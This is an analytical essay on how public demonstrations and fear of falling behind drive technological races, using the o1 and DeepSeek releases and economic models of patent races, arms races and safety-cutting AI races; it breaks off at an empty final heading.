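# How demonstrations by rivals and the fear of falling behind drive technological races

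## What a demonstration tells a rival

A technological race is a contest in which each developer's gain depends on finishing before the others, or close behind them. Governments have raced to build bombs and launch satellites, and companies often race to release products. Many of these contests seem to start or speed up when one side publicly demonstrates what it can do. It is harder to tell how much the demonstration itself contributes, since the other side had its own plans and might have developed the same technology anyway.

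On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence (AI) company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released an early version of o1, a language model that works through a long "chain of thought" before it answers. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved an average of 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics examination for American high-school students, while o1 solved 74 percent. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported these scores but did not explain how to build the model. OpenAI also kept the raw chains of thought from users, and named "competitive advantage" among its reasons. On 20 November, 69 days after the release, the Chinese company DeepSeek opened its own reasoning model to the public. It claimed results at the level of o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released, on AIME and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

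The claim held up in part. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that DeepSeek's preview beat o1-preview on AIME (52.5 percent to 44.6) and MATH (91.6 to 85.5) but trailed it on graduate-level science questions, practical coding tasks and logic puzzles. The full o1, which OpenAI had tested but not yet released, scored well above both on AIME. Still, DeepSeek had released the same kind of model ten weeks after o1-preview, without access to OpenAI's method. The November release may have been a response to the September one.

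### The terms

The *leader* in a race is the developer that is ahead at a given moment, and a *follower* is one that is behind. The two can change places, and a race need not have a finishing line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another and no final invention decides the winner.

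A *demonstration* is an event that shows outsiders what a project can do, such as a test, a launch, a product release, or a published result. The *demonstration effect* is the difference that seeing a demonstration makes to a rival's effort. At a minimum, a demonstration provides an *existence proof*, the knowledge that something can be done but not how to do it. *Fear of falling behind* is the expectation of loss if a rival has a technology and one does not. This fear can be mistaken, and it can arise without a demonstration, from a rumor or a guess about what the rival is doing.

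### Five things a rival can learn

A demonstration most obviously shows a rival that the goal is feasible. Before September 2024, a laboratory could reasonably doubt that any existing method would raise a language model's score on AIME from 12 percent to 74 percent. After that, the only doubt left was whether the laboratory would find the method itself.

A demonstration can also show a rival how much a goal is worth, which sometimes matters more than showing that it can be reached. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied how language models like OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, spread to other developers. He concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but in his view they did not realize how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size.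 He ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up the spread.

A demonstration can also hint at the method. OpenAI did not publish the full recipe for o1, but it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it published curves showing that scores rose both with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Outsiders could infer the general approach from this, but they still had to work out the details. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, an academic attempt to reproduce o1, guessed that it used trees of reasoning steps and a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek's researchers also tried step-grading and tree search, but later listed both among their failures. A simpler scheme worked for them. In the central experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), they rewarded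 correct final answers in a set format and did not grade the reasoning in between.

A rival can also learn from a demonstration how far apart the two sides are. A follower that thought it was level may discover that it is a year behind, or that the leader everybody feared has achieved less than the rumors suggested. A small gap may lead a follower to work harder, while a very large one may lead it to cut its effort or quit, a response known as discouragement.

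Finally, a demonstration can help a rival laboratory get funding. A director who has asked for a larger budget three years running can now point to a competitor's product. Even if the director learned nothing new from the demonstration, the board or ministry that funds the laboratory did. Cottier ranks the sponsorship of computing resources just behind publicity, and the two are probably related, since publicity is one way sponsors hear of a technology.

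A demonstration can show that a technology is feasible, that it is worth having and how to build it. It can also show how far ahead a rival is, and a sponsor may respond to either kind of information. One way to separate these is to imagine the same result coming from a university group with no wish to compete. The technology would look just as feasible, valuable and easy to copy, but there would be no rival to fall behind. If developers would have responded in the same way, it is misleading to say that the race drove them.

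### Ideas, data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible sometimes makes someone else more likely to succeed in building one.

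An *attention hazard* requires no new information. Anyone looking for a powerful technique has a vast number of ideas to try, most of them useless, so pointing out a good one saves them a great deal of work, even if it has been in the open literature for years. Much of what OpenAI published about o1 was an attention hazard. Researchers had written about chains of thought since 2022 and about reinforcement learning for far longer, but in its announcement OpenAI identified the combination of the two as the approach that worked.

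Bostrom considers secrecy an imperfect remedy, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it. He also considers a case in which weapons come in generations and a leader can keep secret no more than about one generation beyond its enemy's level. Introducing new generations faster would then hurry both sides toward more destructive weapons without widening the lead, so a country with a comfortable superiority might do better to go slowly.

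These terms only name the hazards. Bostrom says he does not try to establish how common or serious the hazards are, so his paper cannot show that demonstrations usually bring in rivals. A simple calculation shows why they might not.

### When entry pays

Suppose a project costs 10 and would earn 40 for a developer with the market to itself. A would-be rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the project is feasible, and has to spend the 10 before it can find out. Its expected earnings are 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the cost, so it stays out.

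Now someone else demonstrates the thing. Feasibility goes from 20 percent to certainty, but the market already has an occupant. If a latecomer can still take 40 percent of it, entry is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 and the rival enters. If a latecomer can take only 20 percent, entry is worth 8, and the rival stays out as before. (This is generous to the rival. That one laboratory has done a thing doesn't prove that another one can, with fewer chips or less experienced staff.)

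Before a demonstration, a rival enters if pV > C, where p is the chance that the technology is feasible, V is its value and C is the cost of developing it. After the demonstration, the rival enters if sV > C, where s is the share of the market left for latecomers. With C = 10 and V = 40, the threshold is 25 percent for both p and s. A demonstration can therefore start a race by drawing in a rival that put the chance of feasibility below 25 percent but can still hope for more than a quarter of the market. It can also prevent a race by driving out a rival that put the chance at 50 percent. That rival would have entered before the demonstration, since 0.5 × 40 = 20, but it drops the plan if the leader has left only 20 percent of the market, since 0.2 × 40 = 8.

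A demonstration can also reveal the size of the market or hints of the method, and either can change a rival's decision. The rival that can take only 20 percent of the market stays out when the market is worth 40 and entry costs 10, because its share would be worth only 8. It enters if the demonstration reveals that the market is worth 60, which raises its share to 12, or if hints of the method cut the cost to 7. A demonstration can also settle a disagreement inside the rival organization. If the engineers had put feasibility at 50 percent and wanted the project, but the sponsor had put it at 20 percent and refused, the demonstration ends the argument, provided that enough of the market is left.

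A rival that fears falling behind expects to lose something by staying out, a loss the example has so far set at zero. Suppose the rival will lose 5 if only the leader has the technology, because customers leave or because the technology is a weapon. Entering at a 20 percent share brings in 8 and costs 10, for a loss of 2, while staying out loses 5. The rival now enters a project it expects to lose money on, and it is right to do so if staying out would really lose it 5.

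Much depends on the latecomer's share, and Askell and colleagues list reasons it could be small or large. The first mover may hold patents or secrets, lock in its users, and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. Latecomers can free-ride on the first mover's research, and they know more about the market and the regulations. Some economists they cite argue that the late mover's advantages are often larger. Both the 20 and 40 percent in the example are plausible, so we can't predict from theory alone what a demonstration will do.

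A developer that has already spent 7 of its 10 when the leader gives its demonstration will finish the job, because spending the remaining 3 brings a return of 8. A newcomer facing the same market would not start, because it would have to spend the full 10 for that return. An outsider who sees a demonstration followed by a second product can't tell whether the demonstration prompted the second developer to start or whether that developer was already at work.

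### What would have happened anyway

*Counterfactual acceleration* is how much sooner a rival's project came than it would have without the demonstration. It is worth measuring because it shows how much longer a developer could have kept its lead by staying silent. If DeepSeek would have released its preview on 20 November anyway, OpenAI could not have delayed it by staying silent. If the preview would otherwise have come in 2026, the announcement shortened OpenAI's lead by more than a year. The preview came 69 days after the announcement, which is consistent with either possibility.

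DeepSeek's papers don't establish when it began work on a reasoning model. The training algorithm for R1, the finished model that followed in January 2025 and sent American share prices down, came from earlier work by Shao and colleagues, so part of the method already existed. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, also mentions experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". After some 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3 percent of the AIME problems, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary version. If the experiments took place before OpenAI showed o1 on 12 September, DeepSeek was already working towards a reasoning model. But the quoted phrase may date only the small model, in which case the experiments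 could have come later. The researchers' stated purpose was to use a base model that had never seen reasoning text, which fits this second reading at least as well.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's models themselves helped DeepSeek far more than the news of o1 did. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, a technique called distillation, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that its base model had taken in whatever AI-written text was on the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not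 be certain but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method to be good enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications are fair evidence that DeepSeek didn't need those examples. Neither the accusation nor the denial shows whether the news of o1 made DeepSeek hurry.

The academic team's link to o1 is explicit. Qin and colleagues write that they began in response to o1 and assembled a team after its release, though they also say that matching its performance was not their aim. Their first report covers work up to 8 October. A few weeks later, *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* (2024) surveyed seven efforts that it labelled "attempts to replicate O1", including the team's own two, models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Kunlun, and DeepSeek's preview. These similar models could have appeared within about ten weeks because o1 prompted them all, or because laboratories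 that read the same papers and hire from the same universities were already converging on the same idea.

Few explicit estimates exist of how long rivals would have taken without a demonstration. Cottier estimates that without the publication of the GPT-3 paper and the scaling research behind it, another developer would have needed about 6 months to develop a comparable model or discover the scaling laws, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He says many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. His cases also show that publication dates can make a rival look further behind than it was. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3's publication but didn't publish its paper on Gopher until a year later, so the publication dates were 19 months apart.

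Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the problem. A formal model can be solved with and without news of a rival's progress, which gives an exact counterfactual, but only for an imaginary follower with assumed costs and beliefs. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can show a rival's progress to some players and hide it from others, which isolates the effect in real people, but those people play for small sums and don't have to persuade a ministry. Industry statistics cover many actual firms and can reveal a typical response, but whatever prompted one firm to invest, such as a scientific result or a cheaper component, may also have prompted its competitor. Archives are the best evidence on timing. They can show that a government had approved its project before the other side's test, or what officials feared the morning after, but not what would have happened without the test.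 The recent AI cases offer little evidence on timing, because companies announce their releases but don't disclose when they started work. Participants' statements show the reasons they are willing to give, and a developer that wants money or lighter regulation has a motive to say that a rival is about to win, whether or not it believes so.

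## Models of how a follower decides to speed up or give up

Whenever a follower learns something about the leader, it can spend more, spend less, quit, or carry on as before. Economists have studied this choice since the late 1970s, usually by modeling firms that compete for a patent. In some models the follower quits as soon as it is slightly behind, and in others it works harder than the leader. The result depends on a few assumptions, mainly about whether the follower can overtake the leader and what the loser gets.

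### Races in which nobody is ahead

The earliest models, by Loury (1979) and by Lee and Wilde (1980), have no leader or follower. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), these models relate market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice. Each firm picks a level of spending, which fixes its chance of making the discovery in any given month, regardless of what it spent before. A firm that has worked for ten years is therefore no closer to success than one that started yesterday and spends at the same level.

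Still, news about a rival can matter in such a race. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, restate the Lee–Wilde model for two firms. Let W be the prize, p the firm's chance of success per unit of time, c(p) the cost of working at that speed, q the rival's chance and r the discount rate. Being in the race is then worth

V = (pW − c(p)) / (r + p + q).

The firm raises its speed p until the cost of a little more speed equals the benefit, where c′(p) = W − V. The difference W − V is what the firm gains by winning now instead of racing on. If the prize W is 60 and the race is worth V = 20 to the firm, winning brings a gain of 40. If the rival speeds up and V falls to 10, the gain rises to 50, and the firm speeds up too. The rival responds in the same way when the firm speeds up.

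This result depends on firms paying for research as they go. Spending stops when somebody wins, so a faster rival also shortens the time a firm has to keep spending. A firm that had to pay its whole budget at the start would get no such saving. The model also leaves out partial progress, which is the most obvious news in a demonstration. A firm may learn that its rival has hired more engineers, but not that the rival is halfway to finishing.

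### A race with two steps

Adding one intermediate step makes it possible to fall behind. Suppose each firm completes a step with probability 1/2 per period, at a cost of 7 per period. The first firm to complete both steps wins a prize of 60, which the firms split if they finish in the same period. The leader has just demonstrated that it has completed one step, and the follower still needs to complete both.

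A follower that draws level has an even chance of winning the prize of 60, which is worth 30. The race then lasts another 4/3 periods on average and costs it 9.3, so being level is worth 20.7. While the follower is behind, each period brings a 1/2 chance that the leader finishes, a 1/4 chance that the follower draws level and a 1/4 chance that nothing changes. It therefore catches up one time in three and wins half of those races, which gives it a 1/6 chance overall. If it stays in, the race lasts 16/9 periods on average. The follower quits because staying in would cost 7 × 16/9 = 12.4 for an expected prize of 60/6 = 10.

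Entering made sense at the time. When both firms have two steps to go and each expects the other to quit if it falls behind, entering is worth about 12.9 to each. The project was attractive until the leader's demonstration showed who was ahead.

The follower's decision depends on the *stake*, the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing. So far the stake has been 60, because the loser gets nothing. The table gives the smallest stake for which the follower should keep racing when the leader has one step left.

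| Steps the follower has left | Chance of winning | Expected cost of staying in | Smallest stake worth fighting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 1/2 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| 3 | 1/18 | 13.5 | 242.7 |

The follower drops out because its chance of winning falls by two-thirds with each extra step it is behind. The cost of staying in hardly rises with the gap, since the leader will probably finish soon anyway.

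### What keeps a follower in

A follower may give up even when its odds are good. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled a race that would be profitable for one firm but not for two. A firm's chance of discovery depends only on how long it has been at work, and both firms work at the same pace, so a firm that starts a day late stays a day behind. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing to the end is profitable whatever the rival does, and the follower would then have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it never starts, even though its chance of winning might have been almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity, because any head start is enough.

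A follower competes only if it has some hope of leapfrogging, which means becoming the favorite. Luck can provide that hope. If the project needs a preliminary discovery, the follower may make it first, and the former leader may then have to quit. A delay in seeing the rival's progress can also give the follower hope. In a model of this delay, each firm can advance one unit per period or sprint two units at more than twice the cost, and it sees only where its rival stood at the end of the last period. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both sprint. A follower two or more units behind quits.

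A follower one unit behind may bluff. Suppose the leader needs one more unit, the follower needs two, the prize is 60 and a sprint costs 12. A follower that sprints will tie and collect 30 if the leader saves money by going slowly, but will waste its 12 if the leader sprints too. The leader therefore goes slowly two times in five, which makes the follower's expected gain from a sprint equal to its cost (2/5 × 30 = 12), and the follower sometimes sprints and sometimes quits. A larger prize makes the leader sprint more often and lets a follower one unit behind compete over a longer stretch of the race, but it doesn't help a follower two units behind.

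This result is harsher on followers than the table, where a stake of 243 keeps even a distant follower in the race, because progress here is certain, while the leader in the table may fail several times in a row. Leaders of real research projects do get stuck, so the table is probably more realistic on this point.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, went further than Fudenberg and colleagues, finding that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone and that the rival affects it only in the first stage, if at all. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added technological uncertainty to the model. The follower then stayed in the race but made less effort than the leader, and efforts rose as the gap narrowed.

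Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-step race, and they explain why the follower is torn. Completing the first step would once have put it in the lead, but now it would only draw level, so its next success is worth less. That is a reason to slow down. The leader, meanwhile, usually speeds up as it nears the finish, and a faster rival is a reason to speed up, as in the Lee–Wilde race. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations with a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates, and in none of them did the follower speed up after falling behind. It was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high or the prize was small. When a follower did manage to catch up, both firms worked harder than before. (In a laboratory race reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, too, players tried hardest when tied and least when behind.)

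They could nevertheless construct a case in which one firm's progress makes both speed up. Each firm can work slowly at no cost or quickly at a cost, and each would prefer to work slowly throughout if the other did too. Once either firm completes the first step, both switch to the faster pace, each because the other does. So a demonstration can set off a race that neither firm wants, but this case can't be typical, because it never turned up in the simulations.

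### Hurrying before anyone has shown anything

*Preemption* means moving early to keep a rival from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed it for a technology that already exists and becomes cheaper to adopt over time. In a simplified version, adoption costs 100 today and 10 less each year until it settles at 10 in year 9. The first firm to adopt earns 70 before paying this cost, and the second earns 10 after all its costs.

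A firm that was sure of being first would wait until year 9 and keep 60. But its rival would rather adopt in year 8 and keep 50 than come second and keep 10, so the firm plans to adopt in year 7, and the rival responds by planning for year 6. This stops in year 4, when adoption costs 60 and the first to adopt keeps 10, the same as the second. The threat of preemption brings adoption forward by five years and eliminates the advantage of being first.

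In this model, both firms hurry before any demonstration because each acts on what it expects the other to do. The first launch ends the rush, since the other firm can no longer be first and can wait for the price to fall. An observer who saw both firms hurrying and then one of them launch might well wrongly credit the launch with starting the race.

### Why a follower might outspend the leader

Followers sometimes respond to a leader with a burst of effort. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, starts from two examples. When the chip company Transmeta unveiled its low-power Crusoe processor in 2000, Intel promised to release a version of its Pentium III in the first half of 2001 that would match Crusoe's power consumption. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Doraszelski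 offers these as casual observations, and neither shows what Intel or the genome project would have done without the challenge. But they are hard to reconcile with a model in which the follower always gives way.

His explanation is that past work goes on producing chances of success. A firm's chance of making the discovery at a given moment is

h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z is the knowledge it has accumulated, some of which it gradually forgets. The numbers λ and γ set how much current effort and old knowledge count. If γ is zero, old knowledge is useless and the model turns back into the race in which nobody is ahead. If γ is positive, a firm with plenty of knowledge has a good chance of success even when it spends little, so the leader can economize. The follower has less to fall back on and spends more. There is an exception when knowledge has increasing returns (ψ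 greater than 1), because a small stock is then nearly worthless. A follower that is just starting out spends less than the leader and overtakes it in spending only later.

Grossman and Shapiro's model differs from Doraszelski's in its assumptions about research. In Grossman and Shapiro's, the leader has passed a milestone and is closer to the prize, which makes further effort more rewarding. In Doraszelski's, the leader has a stock of know-how that partly replaces further effort. Most large projects have some of both, so theory doesn't settle whether the leader or the follower should be working harder.

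A follower that outspends the leader is not necessarily reacting to it, so spending levels alone can be misleading about the demonstration effect. Doraszelski works out that effect separately. A firm responds to a rival's progress by raising its effort if it already has enough knowledge itself, and by cutting its effort otherwise. A strong rival means that the race will probably end soon, so a firm with a real chance can afford to spend heavily for a short time. The response also depends on the size of the prize: in one pair of simulations, making the patent a hundred times more valuable changed the response from a cut to an increase. Where current effort helps only by adding to knowledge, a follower always cuts its effort when the leader advances, even though it spends more than the leader throughout.

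Doraszelski also varies what the loser gets. If the winner takes everything, each firm's research harms the other, and both spend more than would be best for them jointly. If the loser can copy the invention at once and earn just as much, each firm's research helps the other, and both hold back in the hope that the other will do the work. In the two-step example, if the loser could still earn 20 by copying, the stake would fall from 60 to 40. A follower one step behind would then give up 12.4 for a chance worth 6.7.

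### The inverted U

A patent race ends when a firm wins the patent, but in many industries the competition to innovate has no such end. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modeled firms that keep innovating one step at a time. In their model, a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after an innovation and its profit before.

Fiercer competition can spur firms that are level with their rivals and discourage those that are behind. In a hypothetical industry, a firm one step ahead earns 20, a firm one step behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 10 each. A level firm gains 10 by moving ahead, and a laggard gains 10 by drawing level. If competition becomes fiercer, so that level firms undercut each other and earn only 2 each, a level firm gains 18 by moving ahead and has a strong reason to do so. A laggard then gains only 2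 by catching up and may not bother.

As competition grows, the balance between these effects shifts, and innovation first rises and then falls, in an inverted U. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so many industries stay level, and added competition raises innovation. Under strong competition, one firm in a level industry soon takes the lead, so more industries consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard, and further competition lowers innovation.

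Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin the firms' profit margins were. Because innovation may itself affect competition, they also used privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused, and the curve looked much the same. It also kept its shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that sample was far smaller and the result was not statistically significant. These results are averages over whole industries, so they are little help in predicting how a firm reacts to a particular feat by a rival, but they support the idea that a firm's response depends on how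 far behind it is.

An endless race may not protect the follower. Askell and colleagues cite research in which perpetual races tend to give the leader a monopoly.

### When losing does harm

The firms in these models can always quit the race. They lose the prize but are otherwise no worse off. Governments racing for weapons often believe they don't have this option, and the two-step example shows what difference that makes.

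Suppose the follower is again one step behind, with a prize of 60, but ending up without the technology costs it a further 20. The stake is then 80, the difference between gaining 60 and losing 20. Staying in is worth 80/6 = 13.3 more than quitting, before a cost of 12.4, so the follower stays in. On average, it will be 19.1 worse off if it stays in and 20 worse off if it quits. Fear of loss can thus sustain a race that the hope of profit alone would not. If the leader faces the same loss, the follower's decision to stay in leaves the leader 11.8 worse off, while the follower gains only 0.9.

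The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who began to study arms races after the First World War, described a contest in which each side's arms threaten the other and there is no finishing line. If x is one country's stock of arms and y is its rival's, the first country's stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g.

Here k is how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, a is how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it, and g is its standing grievance or ambition. For two identical countries with a = 1 and g = 10, arms level off at 20 each if k is 0.5 and at 100 each if k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, they grow without limit. A demonstration would enter the equation as a higher estimate of y, the rival's arms.

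In Richardson's model, a follower never becomes discouraged and arms faster the further ahead its rival is, which is the opposite of what happens in most patent races. This is partly because arms have some value even for the side that has fewer of them, whereas second place in a patent race may be worth nothing. Richardson also assumed that countries react to what they see without considering whether the effort is worthwhile, so his equation can describe a habit of reacting, but we can't use it to work out when a government would do better to stop.

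In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that the hundredth ship adds less to a fleet than the first, while a country that has almost built a nuclear weapon has gained very little. In their model, the first state to reach a threshold, which they think of as transformative AI, is rewarded and the other is penalized. The leader can offer to share some of its technology if the laggard stays out of the race. When minor advances are worth little, this offer prevents a race if the laggard is far enough behind. When minor advances and first place are both worth a lot, it prevents a race only if the laggard is close to the leader.

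The harm from lacking a technology also depends on what the leader would do with it, which a follower has to guess. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this problem central to his work in the 1970s. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, even if nobody intends to attack. His *spiral model* adds that governments misread how their rivals respond. A government knows that its own weapons are for defense and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in reply, the government sees no innocent explanation and concludes that the rival is aggressive.

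In the example, a slight suspicion of the leader is enough to keep the follower in the race. Suppose a hostile leader would inflict a loss of 100 on the follower and a peaceful one would inflict none. The follower needs a stake of 74.7 to keep competing, and the prize supplies 60, so an expected loss of 14.7 makes up the difference. It will therefore stay in the race if it thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the leader is hostile. A leader that knows it is peaceful puts that chance at zero, and may take the follower's persistence as a sign of bad intentions.

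In Jervis's account, an arms race can grow out of misunderstanding, but the rival may also really be aggressive, in which case restraint may encourage it. It can be hard to know which, because a frightened state can behave much like an ambitious one. He argued that the security dilemma is mildest when defense has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons are easy to tell from offensive ones. The second condition would rarely hold for demonstrations of a new general technology.

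### The prediction to test

The models predict that a follower will respond most strongly to a demonstration when the rivals are close, or when it would lose a great deal by being without the technology. They predict the weakest response when the gap is wide and the follower can share in the prize by copying or buying the technology. Their predictions differ for a follower that is far behind and badly frightened. In Richardson's model, such a follower would arm fastest of all, but in the example with a prize of 60, a follower two steps behind keeps racing only if it expects to lose another 183 by being without the technology. Evidence against the predictions would include a distant follower with little to lose that speeds up after a demonstration, or a close and threatened rival that learns of the leader's success and changes nothing.

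## Models of races in which progress is visible or hidden

In most of the patent race models above, firms can see how far their rivals have got. Real developers often can't, and they can choose how much of their own progress to show. Whether openness makes a race faster or more dangerous depends on whether it reveals a developer's capability (how good its technology is) or its restraint (whether it has slowed down or stopped). News about capability can start a rush or stop one. News about restraint usually makes it easier for both sides to stop, though there is an exception.

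Unlike patent races, the races modeled in this section also carry the danger that a careless developer will cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses once how much safety to keep. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. The teams all have the same *enmity*, which is how much a team loses when a rival wins and the rival's AI turns out to be safe.

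A race between two teams illustrates the effect of information. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, that full safety reduces it by 1, and that the loser gets nothing. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both keep full safety, because a team that cut safety slightly would gain no more from the better chance of winning than it would lose from the added risk.

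If each team knows only its own capability, it does best by setting its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops its safety to zero because it gains nothing by losing. The stronger team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves a risk of 80 percent, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Over all possible pairs, the risk averages 42 percent, higher than when each team knows only its own capability.

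*Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that more information raises the danger, but in its own model information sometimes lowers it. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and a loser keeps half the value of a safe win, the risk of disaster is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. The weaker team has something to lose from a disaster, so it doesn't abandon safety entirely, and a leader that can see its lead can take more care.

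### When a small lead decides the race

The highest score always wins in this model, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption for two states competing over a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety, the first state wins with probability

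e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

Publishing both states' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the states are. If they learn they are far apart, they feel less pressure to cut safety, because the one behind can't catch up that way and the one ahead doesn't need to. If they learn they are close, they cut safety drastically, since a little extra speed might decide who wins.

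Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. When m is large and the states are bitter rivals, the danger from close pairs dominates, and public information is riskier than private. As m falls, luck matters more and cutting corners helps less. States that can see they are close then restore their safety quickly. Under private information, safety recovers more slowly, because most of the danger comes from weak states, which guess that they are probably behind and cut corners whoever their rival is. Private information eventually becomes riskier, and in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at m = 6.

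Nobody can measure m directly, so it is hard to know on which side of that line a real race falls. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring m from how confident the participants are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests that the benefit of extra effort was very uncertain. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. On this reading, a race becomes more decisive as it nears its end, so public information would be safer early on and more dangerous later.

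Emery-Xu and colleagues also sort some historical cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and even technically able ones such as Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of the race. South Africa had built six weapons by 1990 without a public test, and its secret program did not prompt rivals to build their own. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Argentina and Brazil had other reasons for restraint, including the technology transfers and the threat of retaliation that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention, and it isn't clear which of South Africa's neighbors could have built a bomb if they had known about its program.

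The model is also of little use for studying counterfactual acceleration, because its states can't enter or leave the race, and news about a rival can't raise their capability, only change how much safety they give up. In an extension, the loser's own tests can also cause a disaster. When the states know nothing about capabilities, each then keeps less safety than in the original model, because it bears the full disadvantage of its own caution while part of the risk depends on the other state. A demonstration that brings in a second developer could therefore be dangerous even if the newcomer never catches up.

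### Deciding what to show

Both models take as given what competitors know about each other's progress, so nobody chooses to reveal it. A real leader decides whether to publish a result, and the two-step race from the previous section shows how much it could gain or lose. A leader with one step left and no competitor expects to work for two more periods at a cost of 7 each, which leaves it 46 of the prize of 60. If a follower one step behind stays in the race, the leader's expected payoff falls to 37.6.

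If a follower is already at work and doesn't know that it is behind, the leader gains 8.4 by showing its result, because the follower then gives up. If nobody else is at work, the same demonstration may prompt a government that badly fears being without the technology to start work and not quit, in which case the leader loses 8.4. The leader's best policy depends on whether its rivals already believe in the project, which it may not know.

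Research on disclosure finds reasons both to reveal progress and to hide it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study of contests by Bimpikis and colleagues for both. A competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, but a proof of concept alone can also attract more competition. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) found that states that arm before bargaining with each other can benefit from secrecy because it gets them a better deal, even when it makes war more likely. In Kydd's 2000 model, the states that tend to arm in private are the ones others think are weak.

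Economists have also studied races to be the first to invest in a risky project, where each firm has some private evidence about whether the project is good. In a 2025 model by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, as summarized in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), disclosing that evidence can either reduce the wasteful rush or make it worse. So the theory gives no general rule for whether a leader that wants to avoid a race should publish.

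A firm can also reveal its position by saying nothing. If everyone expects a leader to show a finished step in order to scare off its rival, the rival infers that a silent firm has nothing to show, and carries on. A firm can hide its position by staying silent only if it might have other reasons for keeping quiet. A firm can easily claim to be far ahead, so a follower that can't check the claim has no reason to give up, and may work harder in case it is true.

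### Waiting for a rival's experiment

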